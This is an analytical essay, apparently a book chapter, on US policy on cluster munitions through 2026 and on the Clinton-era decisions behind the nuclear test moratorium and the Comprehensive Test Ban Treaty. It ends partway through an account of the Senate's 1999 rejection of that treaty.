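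The Red Cross estimates that American bombing in the 1960s and 1970s left 9 to 27 million unexploded bomblets in Laos. They have caused more than 10,000 civilian casualties. In 2003 American and British forces used up to two million bomblets in three weeks in Iraq. In 2006 Israeli strikes left almost a million unexploded bomblets in southern Lebanon, mostly from the last three days of a 34-day war, and drew widespread criticism.

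### Negotiating without the United States

As with landmines, governments first tried the CCW, the forum in Geneva that works by consensus. Its members agreed in 2007 to negotiate on cluster munitions. Norway and others had lost patience with it and started separate talks on a ban the same year. Russia, China, Israel, Egypt, India and Pakistan stayed out of those talks. The participants agreed on a text in Dublin on May 30, 2008, and 94 countries signed it in Oslo that December.

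In 1997 the United States had attended the landmine conference and asked for exceptions. It did not send even an observer to the cluster munitions negotiations, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, a profile by campaigners who track the treaty. It worked through its allies instead.

The main US concern was "interoperability", the ability of members and non-members to fight together. The draft treaty, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2008), forbade members to "assist, encourage or induce anyone" to do what the treaty banned. A British officer at a NATO headquarters who passed a target to an American artillery unit might have broken the treaty if the unit fired cluster shells at it. A cautious British government might have pulled its officers out of the headquarters to avoid that risk.

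Article 21 of the final text lets members take part in military operations with countries that have not joined. Norway accepted the article only "reluctantly", according to the US State Department's *Demarche to Norway Regarding Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), a cable telling the embassy in Oslo what to raise with the Norwegian government. NATO allies and other close US partners had pressed for it. Washington therefore got its most important demand into a treaty it had not helped negotiate, whereas it took part in the 1997 landmine treaty negotiations and got nothing. This was probably because the allies wanted Article 21 too, since they expected to keep fighting beside American troops.

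State then pressed for a broad reading of the article. Just before the signing ceremony, the US State Department (2008) warned its embassies that a strict interpretation could stop American forces from storing cluster munitions in member countries, moving them through those countries, or operating with their troops. It asked the embassies to find out each government's position and to seek consultations before any government restricted military cooperation. The United States made a similar approach to Canada.

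Afghanistan was the hardest case. According to cables described by the Arms Control Association, President Hamid Karzai assured Washington in February 2008 that his country would not sign, then signed "at the last moment" while the United States still had a small stockpile there. In instructions to its embassy in Kabul that December, the State Department claimed that Article 21 allowed American forces to "store, transfer, and use" cluster munitions on a member's territory.

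Campaigners disputed this. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2011) pointed out that the same article obliges members to discourage others from using the weapons, and argued that the treaty could not sensibly require that and also let members help. This argument is weak for the British officer, because the article plainly allows joint operations. It is much stronger against American stockpiles in member countries, because a government that lets the United States keep the weapons on its territory is doing more than fighting alongside American forces.

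### What State officials argued

In public, State made the military's case. Stephen Mull, who was running its political-military bureau, told reporters in May 2008 that cluster munitions were an important part of American defense strategy. He wanted "technological fixes" that would make bomblets harmless after a war. A month earlier Richard Kidd, who ran the State office that pays for clearing unexploded weapons, had written that American forces "cannot fight by design or by doctrine" without at least the possibility of using cluster munitions. In some units, he wrote, they made up half of the artillery and rocket fire available. Kidd's office probably had more institutional reason to support a ban than any other part of the department.

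The US position changed little when Barack Obama became president in 2009. That November, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, announced that the treaty's terms could not fully protect American security interests.

The leaked cables fit these statements. The political-military bureau's leaders classified several of the cables, and the one to Kabul gave the weapons' continuing "military utility" as the reason for refusing to sign, a phrase the Pentagon had used in its policy six months earlier. The US State Department's *Guidance on Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) gave embassies talking points for answering criticism.

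The evidence therefore shows State defending the Pentagon's position, with no sign of a dispute between them. It is weaker evidence of what everyone at State thought, and someone there may have favored the treaty. Embassies receive their instructions after Washington has decided, so a bureau that had lost the argument would not normally appear in a cable or a spokesman's statement.

The 2008 refusal is not scored because only one side's position is on record. Counting it as a loss for State would suggest that State had opposed the Pentagon on it. The refusal is still evidence against assuming that State will take up a humanitarian cause because many allies have.

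### The 1 percent promise

On June 19, 2008, less than three weeks after governments agreed on the treaty text in Dublin, the Pentagon set its own limit on cluster munitions. After 2018, American forces could use only those that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded, with no waivers allowed. Until then, a combatant commander, the senior officer for a region or mission, had to approve the use of any that exceeded that rate.

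The Pentagon had taken the same approach to "smart" landmines, treating the weapon's reliability as the problem. The military had ten years to replace its stocks, and the Army soon stopped buying a rocket warhead whose bomblets failed up to 5 percent of the time.

Congress applied the same failure limit to exports. A spending law that Obama signed in December 2009 allowed the sale or transfer of cluster munitions only if no more than 1 percent of their bomblets would fail across the conditions in which forces would use them, and only if the recipient agreed not to use them where civilians were known to be present. Later spending laws repeated the restriction. It was stronger than the Pentagon's policy because the Pentagon could not revoke it, but it did not cover the American military's own use.

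The Obama administration also tried to negotiate a weaker agreement, a new CCW protocol, which State and the Pentagon promoted together. In November 2011, Koh and William Lietzau, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, shared a press call that the State Department published as *CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions Would Have Immediate and Tangible Humanitarian Effect* (2011).

The argument for the protocol, as for negotiating on landmines in Geneva, was that Russia and China might accept the result. Opponents of the convention also supported a protocol. In *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, Groves and Bromund (2011) called the convention unverifiable and unenforceable, and argued that it gave insurgents a reason to hide among civilians. They wanted a CCW protocol that took account of American military needs.

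That November, the CCW's members failed to reach an agreement, as they had in 2008 and 2009. The administration said it would keep following the Pentagon's 2008 policy, which was now the only limit on American use of cluster munitions.

On November 30, 2017, thirteen months before that limit was to take full effect, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed a policy replacing it. The new policy allowed commanders to use less reliable munitions "in extremis" and allowed the military to keep its existing stocks until it had enough better ones, with no deadline. Only new purchases still had to meet the 1 percent standard or have "advanced features" that reduced the danger from duds.

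The old policy allowed no waivers, but Shanahan could replace it with his signature alone. His memo gave two main reasons for doing so. Rival powers had developed ways to keep American forces at a distance, and several years of budgets had included too little money for replacements. He and the admiral commanding American forces in the Pacific also argued that the existing arsenal was necessary for a possible war with North Korea. Rivals' capabilities had indeed changed since 2008. The budget argument is less persuasive, because the Pentagon had set the deadline itself and helped write the budgets that made it impossible to meet. Clinton's promise on landmines had run into the same problem, since it too depended on the Pentagon finding alternatives.

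### The 2023 decision on Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American diplomats condemned its use of cluster munitions. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the ambassador to the United Nations, told the General Assembly that March that the weapons were "banned under the Geneva Convention", according to Stars and Stripes (2023). Her claim was legally doubtful, because the treaty that bans them binds only its members, and Russia is not one. Her statement also made it more awkward when Ukraine, which had used cluster munitions itself, asked the United States for some later that year.

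Biden and his advisers debated the request for more than six months. At a meeting in the last week of June 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and several other senior advisers recommended sending the weapons, though they said they had deep reservations, according to The Japan Times (2023).

A senior State Department official described Blinken's reasons in *Tortured path to US decision to send Ukraine cluster munitions*, a news report from that July. Blinken overcame his humanitarian concerns about the weapons partly because the United States and its allies could not make ordinary artillery shells fast enough to prevent a coming shortage, and partly because Ukraine gave assurances about how it would use the bomblets. By the end, Biden's national security team was unanimous.

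State also had to consider its allies, since most of NATO had joined the treaty. Its spokesman, Matthew Miller, said the department had consulted them first and did not expect the decision to "crack the unity" behind Ukraine (Ukrainska Pravda, *US Department of State reports how they made decisions on cluster munitions*, 2023). He was mostly right. Spain objected, and Britain, Canada and Germany restated their opposition to the weapons, but the German president said his country should not block the Americans.

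Officials outside the State Department also hesitated. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the government had been "agonizing" for months over moral and humanitarian questions. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the White House had put off the decision for as long as it could, according to The Times of Israel's *US to send cluster bombs to Ukraine; Biden defends supplying controversial munition* (2023). But Biden told an interviewer that he "took the recommendation of the Defense Department", as quoted by Asia Times.

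These officials were explaining an unpopular decision, so they had reason to sound reluctant. But the delay makes their accounts more believable, because Ukraine had put the weapons at the top of its list and senior Republicans in Congress had publicly urged Biden to send them. It is unclear how much of the delay came from the State Department.

This counts as another case in which no agency lost. Blinken had doubts but recommended the transfer, and no other agency is known to have opposed it when Biden decided. State may have slowed the decision, but its view changed as the supply of shells ran down.

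### How the transfer got around the 1 percent law

On July 7, 2023, the administration announced that it would send Ukraine artillery shells known as dual-purpose improved conventional munitions. The Pentagon put their failure rate at below 2.35 percent, based on five tests between 1998 and 2020. Even by that figure, they could fail at more than twice the rate Congress allowed for exports.

The administration used two sections of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961. Section 506 lets a president send weapons from American stocks in an emergency. Section 614 lets a president provide aid "without regard to" other laws after determining that doing so is important to American security. Those laws include the export restriction, which was the only limit on cluster munitions that Congress had written into law. Biden delegated both powers to Secretary of State Blinken the same day, and Blinken used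 Section 614 to waive the restriction for up to $122 million in aid.

On July 13 the House voted 276 to 147 against a ban on sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. Biden had earlier made an exception for South Korea too, giving Blinken a similar power to approve up to $6.8 million in sales of cluster munitions technology.

Kahl called the shells "a bridge" until factories could make enough ordinary ones. More shipments followed, including missiles with cluster warheads that the administration sent secretly that autumn. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted at least seven announced transfers by October 2024.

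### Were the weapons worth the duds?

The military argument in 2023 was stronger than the general one from 2008. Ukraine was short of shells, and one cluster shell can replace several ordinary ones against dispersed troops, which also reduces wear on gun barrels. Sullivan added the humanitarian argument that duds would hurt some Ukrainians, but so would a Russian advance into more of the country. Ukraine would also be firing on its own land, and its government would have to deal with the results.

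Ukraine promised to use the shells only against Russian forces on Ukrainian territory, keep them out of cities, record where they fell and clear those areas first after the war. It sent its first report that August, and American officials were satisfied with it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Says Ukraine Gives Cluster Munitions Assurances*.

Critics replied that promises about aim do not make a bomblet more reliable. A statement published by Common Dreams (2023) put the failure rate at 6 percent or more, which would mean at least 6,000 duds for every 100,000 bomblets. The Pentagon's figure implies fewer than 2,350, and the legal limit would allow 1,000. Nobody has settled which estimate is right for Ukrainian fields. Recording where the shells landed should make clearance faster, but people will farm some of that land before the clearance teams arrive.

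The argument about failure rates also leaves out a large part of the harm. Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026) summarizes the campaigners' latest global count, which found 1,063 people killed or injured by cluster munitions in 2025, 87 percent of them civilians. Attacks caused 946 of those casualties and leftover bomblets 117. Even perfectly reliable bomblets would have hit the people hurt in attacks, so the 1 percent standard does not protect them. A ban on use would, if the countries fighting accepted it. Leftover bomblets keep killing for decades, as in Laos, so one year's figures understate their share of the harm.

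### Where policy and the treaty stand in late 2026

The convention has 112 members, and another 12 countries have signed it without ratifying. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave. At least 47 countries condemned its decision. Its defense minister had told parliament that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use. Vanuatu joined six months after Lithuania left. Since governments adopted the treaty in 2008, 42 members have destroyed all their declared stocks, 179 million bomblets in total, and no member is confirmed to have used the weapons. The members met in Laos for a review conference in September 2026, and they now have a new five-year action plan.

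American policy has moved further from the treaty. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Only Russia also voted against it, while 138 countries voted in favor. That autumn the Pentagon had signed a three-year contract to buy cluster munitions from Israel, whose last known manufacturer had stopped making them by 2020. Campaigners also found evidence that the United States intends to resume its own production.

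American forces last used cluster munitions in 2009, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), although American officials have dated the last use to 2003. The National (2026) reports that the campaigners' monitoring group could not verify allegations that Israel, the United States or both used them in Iran during the 2026 war.

In August 2026 State notified Congress of a plan for Türkiye to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) reports that they had been in Turkish stockpiles for decades. Most are artillery shells, but the plan includes 2,524 M26 rockets, whose submunitions would leave about 163,000 duds at a 10 percent failure rate. In a notice about 70 missiles in the same package (Congressional Record, 2026), State wrote that the government was prepared to authorize the transfer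 after weighing "human rights, and arms control considerations", among other factors. Ukraine and Türkiye were still negotiating the sale that month.

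## How did the White House come to back a complete nuclear test ban?

Countries test nuclear warheads by exploding them, to learn whether a new design works or an old one still does. The United States has done this more than 1,000 times. President Kennedy's 1963 treaty moved the tests underground, and two agreements in the 1970s limited each explosion to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. In July 1993 President Clinton extended a pause in testing that Congress had imposed, and in August 1995 he proposed a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small. The Pentagon had asked for something else both times, and so had the State Department in 1993.

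Another treaty set a deadline for both decisions. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five that already had them promised to work toward giving them up. Many of the countries without nuclear weapons saw a complete test ban as the proof that the five were serious. The United States badly wanted to make the NPT permanent, and the members would decide whether to do so in 1995.

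### The law that forced a decision

Russia and France had stopped testing by the autumn of 1992, when Congress passed the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment. President George H. W. Bush opposed it but signed it because its Senate sponsors had attached it to a spending bill that funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, a state he needed in that year's election.

The amendment banned all American tests until July 1, 1993. From then until September 30, 1996, it allowed up to 15 tests of safety and reliability, including some for Britain, which tested its own warheads in Nevada. After that, it banned testing unless another country tested. According to the White House's *Presidential Review Directive/NSC-19* (1993), testing could resume only after the president had sent Congress a report, with a plan for a complete ban, and 90 days had passed without Congress voting to object. This meant there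 would be no tests if Clinton did nothing, whereas on landmines the military kept its weapons whenever the president put off a decision.

Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, signed the directive on March 3, 1993, and gave the agencies less than four weeks to review the whole subject. Robert Bell, the NSC's senior director for defense policy and arms control, ran the review. Lake asked some open questions, such as what reliability problems to expect 10, 20 and 30 years after the last test. But he also told the group to identify a program of tests that the amendment would permit, so the review began by assuming there would be some tests.

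### ACDA's lone vote

In February Bell had suggested that a test ban treaty should allow explosions of up to one kiloton, because monitors might not detect anything smaller. According to Thomas Graham's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium*, the defense secretary's office had similar ideas, and every national security agency wanted to carry out the 15 tests. Graham had a vote as acting director of ACDA, a job he held only because Bush's appointees had resigned and the State Department, which hoped to absorb the agency, did not want them replaced.

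Colleagues advised Graham to stay neutral. He decided to oppose both the one-kiloton threshold and the tests, but warned the other agencies first. Lynn Davis, State's under secretary for international security, sent a vague reply. Lieutenant General Barry McCaffrey, who handled the issue for the Joint Chiefs, was more encouraging. Graham recalled to ADST that McCaffrey said ACDA's job was to defend the NPT and the chiefs would argue the other side. According to Graham, McCaffrey added that some men "in striped pants" had recently asked for the chiefs' help in abolishing ACDA, and that he had thrown them out of his office.

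The administration dropped the one-kiloton idea that spring, but participants remember the reasons differently. Graham recalls that the defense secretary's office began to move away from it in March, around the time he was arguing that other countries would not see such a treaty as a ban at all. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who joined the White House staff that September, wrote in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists that the cause was a leak to the *Washington Post*. Senators who had pushed the amendment through then sent Clinton a stiff letter. The leak probably had more effect than Graham's argument, because he had no allies yet and the senators had just shown that they could impose their views on a president.

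The agencies settled on a treaty with no general threshold but an exception for experiments that released no more energy than four pounds of TNT. They also wanted withdrawal to be easy after ten years. Graham went along with both so that he could concentrate on the 15 tests.

He thought the case for the tests was poor. By his account, the law allowed five a year, three of them for new safety devices that would have cost about $6 billion and that the military had no interest in buying. One of the devices was a fire-resistant warhead core for bombers that no longer stood on alert.

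### O'Leary asks for more time

The tests needed approval from Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, because her department's laboratories designed the warheads. She was a lawyer and former utility executive with no background in nuclear weapons. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) reports that her staff proposed the maximum of 15 tests, with six for the Livermore laboratory, six for Los Alamos and three for Britain. To their astonishment, she said she needed to learn more before deciding.

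Her staff then invited von Hippel, who had written a paper against testing, to hear the laboratories present their case. He suggested that they also invite Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert. The laboratories wanted tests to check each type of warhead in the stockpile, try out sturdier designs and fill gaps in their understanding of the physics. They argued that nobody could keep American warheads working without tests, because designers had refined them so far to get the most power from the least weight.

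Kidder and von Hippel doubted that the proposed tests met the amendment's conditions. A safety test had to involve a specific new feature for an existing warhead. The laboratories had only one to offer, a chemical explosive less likely to go off in an accident, and the Navy had already refused to put it in its missiles. For a reliability test, the president had to certify that the test was vital to national security, but the laboratories did not seem to have specific doubts about any weapon.

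Two other guests thought there were political reasons to test. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist and longtime government adviser, believed that the Senate would not approve a test ban without the laboratory directors' support, and that the directors would want the tests first. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defense and energy, wanted to let Britain test and thought the United States might as well join in. Preparations for one joint test were almost complete, with the instruments already hanging above a 1,600-foot hole in Nevada.

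Von Hippel recalls that when it was clear O'Leary was not convinced, the director of the Sandia laboratory told her that the laboratories could agree with her if they got as much money for not testing as they had been getting for testing.

### Which side was the State Department on?

The cabinet-level officials met twice in May 1993. Graham attended both meetings, and his two accounts give these positions:

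| Official | First meeting | Second meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Warren Christopher, secretary of state | Carry out the 15 tests | Carry out the 15 tests |
| Les Aspin, defense secretary | Carry out the 15 tests | Carry out the 15 tests |
| Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Sided with Christopher and Aspin | Would follow O'Leary's judgment |
| Hazel O'Leary, energy secretary | Asked for two more weeks | Extend the moratorium |
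| John Gibbons, White House science adviser | Extend the moratorium | Extend the moratorium |
| Thomas Graham, ACDA | Extend the moratorium | Extend the moratorium |

Christopher and Aspin argued that the amendment was a political deal for 15 tests. Graham replied that if the United States tested, Russia and France would probably follow, and countries without nuclear weapons would not agree to a permanent NPT. He also asked how Washington could persuade Ukraine to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory while demonstrating how useful warheads were. At the second meeting, O'Leary brought two laboratory experts, who said the stockpile would stay safe and reliable for at least ten years without tests. Powell then said that the stockpile was the energy secretary's responsibility and that he wanted to test only if she told him he needed to.

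Von Hippel, who was not there, writes that he had "been told" that the secretaries of state and defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all opposed O'Leary. Graham's account confirms this for Christopher and Aspin, but says Powell opposed her only at the first meeting. Powell's change of position mattered because it let Clinton side with O'Leary without overruling the military.

That June, Pringle's news article *Time runs out as Clinton dithers over nuclear test* also reported that State backed the tests to keep good relations with Britain. According to the article, the Pentagon recommended the tests but did not want to pay for them, and ACDA led the opposition.

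Graham had spent the spring defending his agency against State, so he had some reason to remember the department unkindly. But Pringle had no part in that fight and wrote before anyone knew who would win. After 16 months in the White House, von Hippel complained that State "tends to follow the Pentagon's lead" on arms control. Many of the NSC's records of the review are still closed, according to the Clinton Library's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban*, and they may contain objections from officials below Christopher. But on the available evidence, ACDA, the Energy Department and the science adviser argued for restraint, and State opposed them.

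### Clinton's choice, and China's test

By June the plan had shrunk from 15 tests to nine, three of them British. Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador to the disarmament talks in Geneva, told ADST that Clinton at one point nearly asked for them. But 36 senators and 100 House members publicly demanded an extension of the moratorium, according to The Independent's *Clinton to extend ban on nuclear testing*, and Britain's intense lobbying did not outweigh their demand. Lake also consulted senior senators, including Sam Nunn, the leading Democrat on defense, and found that they would support an extension.

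On July 3 Clinton extended the moratorium until September 1994, provided no other country tested. He accepted that more tests could bring some improvements in safety and reliability, but thought they would do too much harm to the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

This counts as a lasting win for the arms-control side, although State was among the losers. The first Trump administration reaffirmed the moratorium in 2018, and the Biden administration did so in 2022 (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

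Clinton's condition came up almost immediately, when American intelligence found in late August 1993 that China was preparing a nuclear test. Graham remembers the cabinet-level meeting that followed as an anticlimax. Aspin said the United States should not let Beijing decide its policy, Christopher seconded him, and everyone else agreed.

Other evidence suggests the question was less settled. On September 17 O'Leary wrote to Clinton that he urgently needed to reinforce his commitment to the moratorium. Her letter, the Department of Energy's *Memorandum for the President of the United States* (1993), argued that threatening to test would not stop China, since the United States would need six to nine months to prepare, and that if the United States did test, the other nuclear powers would probably follow.

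China tested a nuclear weapon in early October. Clinton then put off the final decision on whether to test and ordered the Energy Department to get ready to test in 1994, according to the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-15* (1993). He never ordered a test, but the policy was not settled for good at the unanimous September meeting, contrary to what Graham suggests.

### From four pounds to zero

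Formal negotiations on a test ban opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that decides by consensus. The hardest question was how small an explosion the treaty should ban.

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, measured by the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. In a modern warhead, chemical explosives squeeze a hollow plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. Hydrogen gas inside the core then fuses and releases extra neutrons, which speed up the reaction, a process called boosting. This first stage, the primary, sets off a second stage. A low-yield test stops partway through this sequence, so a limit on yield also limits what the testers can learn.

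The United States wanted the treaty to allow explosions of up to four pounds. According to Ledogar, Russia wanted ten tons and France at one point suggested 200 tons. Russia and China complained that only the Americans knew how to learn anything from explosions as small as four pounds. Von Hippel felt partly responsible for the American position. He had suggested these tiny experiments to O'Leary in 1993 as a substitute for some of the 15 tests, and he later decided that they gave other countries an excuse to propose larger exceptions. By early 1995, Russian and Chinese foreign ministry officials were hinting that their weapons designers would accept a complete ban more easily than a four-pound limit.

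The treaty's "zero yield" standard forbids any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, according to a State Department report quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Scientists can still compress plutonium with explosives in experiments that stop short of such a reaction.

### Why the Pentagon wanted 500 tons

The NPT's members made it permanent in May 1995 and agreed to complete a test ban by the end of 1996. The administration had waited for that decision, and for France's presidential election, before reconsidering its own position.

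On June 18 Defense Secretary William Perry said the government was considering everything from no tests to underground explosions of several hundred tons. *Clinton drops nuclear bombshell* (Carlin, 1995) reports that senior Pentagon officials were urging the largest option and that State officials were "strongly opposed". Perry said his department had not yet decided.

According to one newspaper report, State was arguing for restraint in 1995. Its situation had changed since 1993 because American diplomats had just promised the rest of the world a test ban by a fixed date, and they would have had to persuade other governments in Geneva to accept the Pentagon's exception.

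Bell explained the Pentagon's reasoning in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). The agencies agreed that no tests would be necessary once the laboratories had built new facilities for checking warheads by other means, which would take about ten years. The Defense Department worried that, before then, an essential type of warhead might develop a fault so basic that engineers would have to remanufacture the whole design. Before relying on the new version, they would want to explode its primary at least far enough to see the boosting begin, which takes a yield of about 500 tons. The department wanted the treaty to permit tests only in that case.

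### What the JASON scientists concluded

That summer JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on secret technical questions, studied whether small tests would help. Drell, who had favored testing on political grounds in 1993, was the chairman. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, reported on August 3 that the United States could have high confidence in every type of warhead it planned to keep. They based this partly on about 150 tests of modern types over the previous 20 years. They then went through what it could learn at each yield:

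| Yield | Who wanted the treaty to allow it | What a test could show |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 pounds | United States until August 1995 | At best, that an accidental detonation of the chemical explosive would not cause a nuclear explosion, which earlier tests had already established |
| Up to 100 tons | Russia, up to 10 tons | Part of the reaction before boosting, a possibly misleading guide to performance |
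| About 500 tons | The Pentagon, in an emergency | Whether boosting begins |
| Above 10 kilotons | Nobody | Whether the primary reaches full yield and sets off the second stage |

Drell and colleagues accepted that 500-ton tests could add to long-term confidence in the stockpile. But engineers would have to test the remanufactured warheads, perhaps decades later, so the tests would have to continue indefinitely. The treaty would then limit the size of tests rather than ban them.

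This objection applies better to a regular testing program than to the Pentagon's proposal, which was for a single emergency within ten years. A stronger objection to the proposal is the scientists' finding that certifying the repair of a very serious fault might require a test of more than 10 kilotons, at least 20 times what the Pentagon was asking for. The exception might therefore have been too small for the emergency meant to justify it. In that case, the scientists said, the United States could withdraw from the treaty under the "supreme national interest" clause that such treaties normally contain.

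Their conclusions depended on the United States developing no new types of warhead and paying for decades of steady maintenance and research.

### France, Russia and the chances of a treaty

In June, France's new president, Jacques Chirac, had announced a last series of up to eight tests in the Pacific, which outraged much of the world. On July 14 he hinted that France would then accept a complete ban, and on August 10 French diplomats in Geneva appeared to confirm it. Clinton made his decision that night. Perry had given Clinton his recommendation the week before, which suggests that France's shift made the choice easier but did not cause it.

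The state of the negotiations probably mattered more. Bell said the administration had concluded that its chances of getting a treaty with a 500-ton exception were "very remote". Clinton gave the reasons in a letter to Russian President Boris Yeltsin, included in the Clinton Library's *CTB, October-December 1995* (1995). If only the five nuclear powers could carry out small tests, he wrote, the other countries would call the treaty discriminatory and refuse to sign. If everyone could, countries outside the NPT might use the tests to improve their weapons. He was arguing against Russia's ten-ton limit, but the same objections applied even more strongly to the Pentagon's 500-ton limit. He told Yeltsin he did not think the four-pound limit gave the United States an advantage, but would give it up anyway.

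On August 11, 1995, Clinton announced that the United States would seek a zero-yield test ban. Russia later agreed, and India became the last major obstacle. When India blocked the finished text in Geneva, Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, where no country had a veto. Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996.

### The price of consent

Clinton attached six conditions, known as safeguards, to American membership. The International Information Programs' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* lists them:

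1. a "stockpile stewardship" program to keep warheads safe and reliable without nuclear tests
2. modern laboratories that can attract and keep good scientists
3. the ability to resume testing if the treaty no longer bound the United States
4. research on better ways to detect other countries' tests
5. intelligence on foreign nuclear arsenals and weapons programs
6. a promise to consider withdrawal if an essential type of warhead failed

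He also set up an annual certification of the stockpile. If the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify high confidence in a warhead they considered critical, the president would be "prepared to withdraw" and test, in consultation with Congress. Before going to the president, the two secretaries would hear from the laboratory directors, the commander of the nuclear forces, and others.

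The sixth safeguard gave the Pentagon almost nothing legally, because the treaty was going to have a withdrawal clause anyway and Clinton promised only to be ready to use it. It mattered more politically, since he had said in public, before the negotiations ended, what kind of failure would justify withdrawing and whose advice he would take.

Stewardship was much more expensive. The laboratories would study old test data, take warheads apart, set off non-nuclear explosions and simulate the rest on very fast computers. Clinton had ordered the program in November 1993, and by then the Sandia director's offer to O'Leary was becoming government policy. When von Hippel arrived at the White House that September, he found Bell making the budget office give the Energy Department's weapons program at least $3.6 billion a year, or $36 billion over the ten years it needed to build the new facilities.

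Each laboratory director named the investments he considered essential to his support for a test ban. The largest was Livermore's National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion building with 192 huge lasers. Some officials had thought Livermore redundant after the Cold War, and the project gave the laboratory a reason to stay open.

Spending kept rising. By 2019, according to von Hippel, the weapons budget was well above its Cold War level even after adjusting for inflation, although the number of operational warheads had fallen by about 80 percent. He blames stewardship for only part of the increase, and the department's poor management also contributed. But the arms-control side got a test ban by agreeing to a large and lasting nuclear weapons budget.

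The Joint Chiefs' 1963 safeguards had also lasted. One was the ability to resume atmospheric tests, and Pringle found crews still on standby for this in 1993, at an estimated $20 million a year. Clinton replaced it with a requirement to be able to test underground within two to three years of a decision, which was still the goal three decades later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*.

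### Did Clinton overrule the Pentagon?

Cornwell (1995), in *US backs end to nuclear testing*, wrote that Clinton had rejected a request for 500-ton explosions, "overruling his Pentagon advisers". But Bell told reporters that all the relevant agencies had unanimously recommended the decision and that no one had been overruled.

Perry's own statement supports Bell. According to *Safe, Reliable Nuclear Stockpile Is U.S. Goal, Perry Says* (Porth, 1995), Perry considered four options, from no tests to full-yield tests, and consulted the Joint Chiefs, the laboratories and outside scientists. He decided that low-yield tests would have limited value and recommended stewardship without them. He said the chiefs agreed that stewardship and the safeguards would protect the stockpile well enough.

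Perry and Bell were presenting a new policy and had good reason to hide any disagreement. But Perry would have taken a risk by misstating the chiefs' views, since any senator could have asked them. The chiefs also later endorsed the treaty. Cornwell also misdescribes the Pentagon's request, which was for permission to test in an emergency.

But Bell's description leaves out how the agencies became unanimous. He confirmed in the same briefing that the Defense Department had proposed a treaty with a 500-ton exception, and that Clinton chose a treaty without one. Bell called the promise to consider withdrawal a different solution to the same problem that would cause less difficulty in the negotiations. It also gave the Pentagon less than it had proposed, because a future president would have to withdraw from the treaty to run a test that the Pentagon's version would have allowed.

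The evidence therefore supports Bell on the final recommendation. The Pentagon's leaders gave up their proposal before Clinton decided, in return for the safeguards and a well-funded stewardship program, so they were not overruled. The outcome still counts as a win for the arms-control side under the rule set out earlier, because the Defense Department was on record as wanting a different treaty.

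## Why did the Senate reject a test ban the Joint Chiefs had endorsed?

President Clinton sent the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) to the Senate in September 1997, a year after he signed it. The chairman and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the four service chiefs and four former chairmen endorsed the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *An American Tragedy*. Yet on October 13, 1999, the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, leaving it 19 votes short of the required two thirds. It was the first security treaty the Senate had voted down since the Treaty of Versailles, nearly 80 years earlier.

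### Two years of delay and twelve days of debate

Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on the treaty. In January 1998 he told Clinton that his committee would not consider it until the administration submitted two unrelated agreements: amendments to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

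The White House hoped to meet part of this demand after Russia ratified a separate nuclear arms treaty, but the Russian parliament did not act. Clinton's impeachment and the war over Kosovo then took up the first half of 1999. Clinton never appointed a coordinator to win Senate approval for the test ban, as he had for NATO's expansion.

In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators asked for hearings. Helms sarcastically suggested that one of them, Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, write to Clinton about the two missing agreements. In September Dorgan threatened to hold up the Senate's other business.

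Opponents thought the White House was behind this pressure and began preparing for a vote. Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona and James Schlesinger, the former defense and energy secretary who had favored more tests in 1993, quietly lobbied uncommitted Republicans. Kyl later said that 34 senators had agreed by September 14 to vote no, just enough to defeat the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*. Unaware of this, Democratic leaders met Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, on September 22 and planned a non-binding resolution calling for a vote by the following March. They decided that Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, was unlikely to suddenly call a vote himself.

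Lott did so a week later. The Democrats negotiated for a few more days and accepted his final offer on October 1, because they feared that the next chance would not come until 2001. Each party could propose only one amendment. Senators and the administration had negotiated conditions for the treaty banning chemical weapons, but this schedule left no room for that. The White House compared it with the time the Senate had given earlier treaties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*:

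| Treaty | Days of committee hearings | Days on the Senate floor |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defenses (1972) | 8 | 18 |
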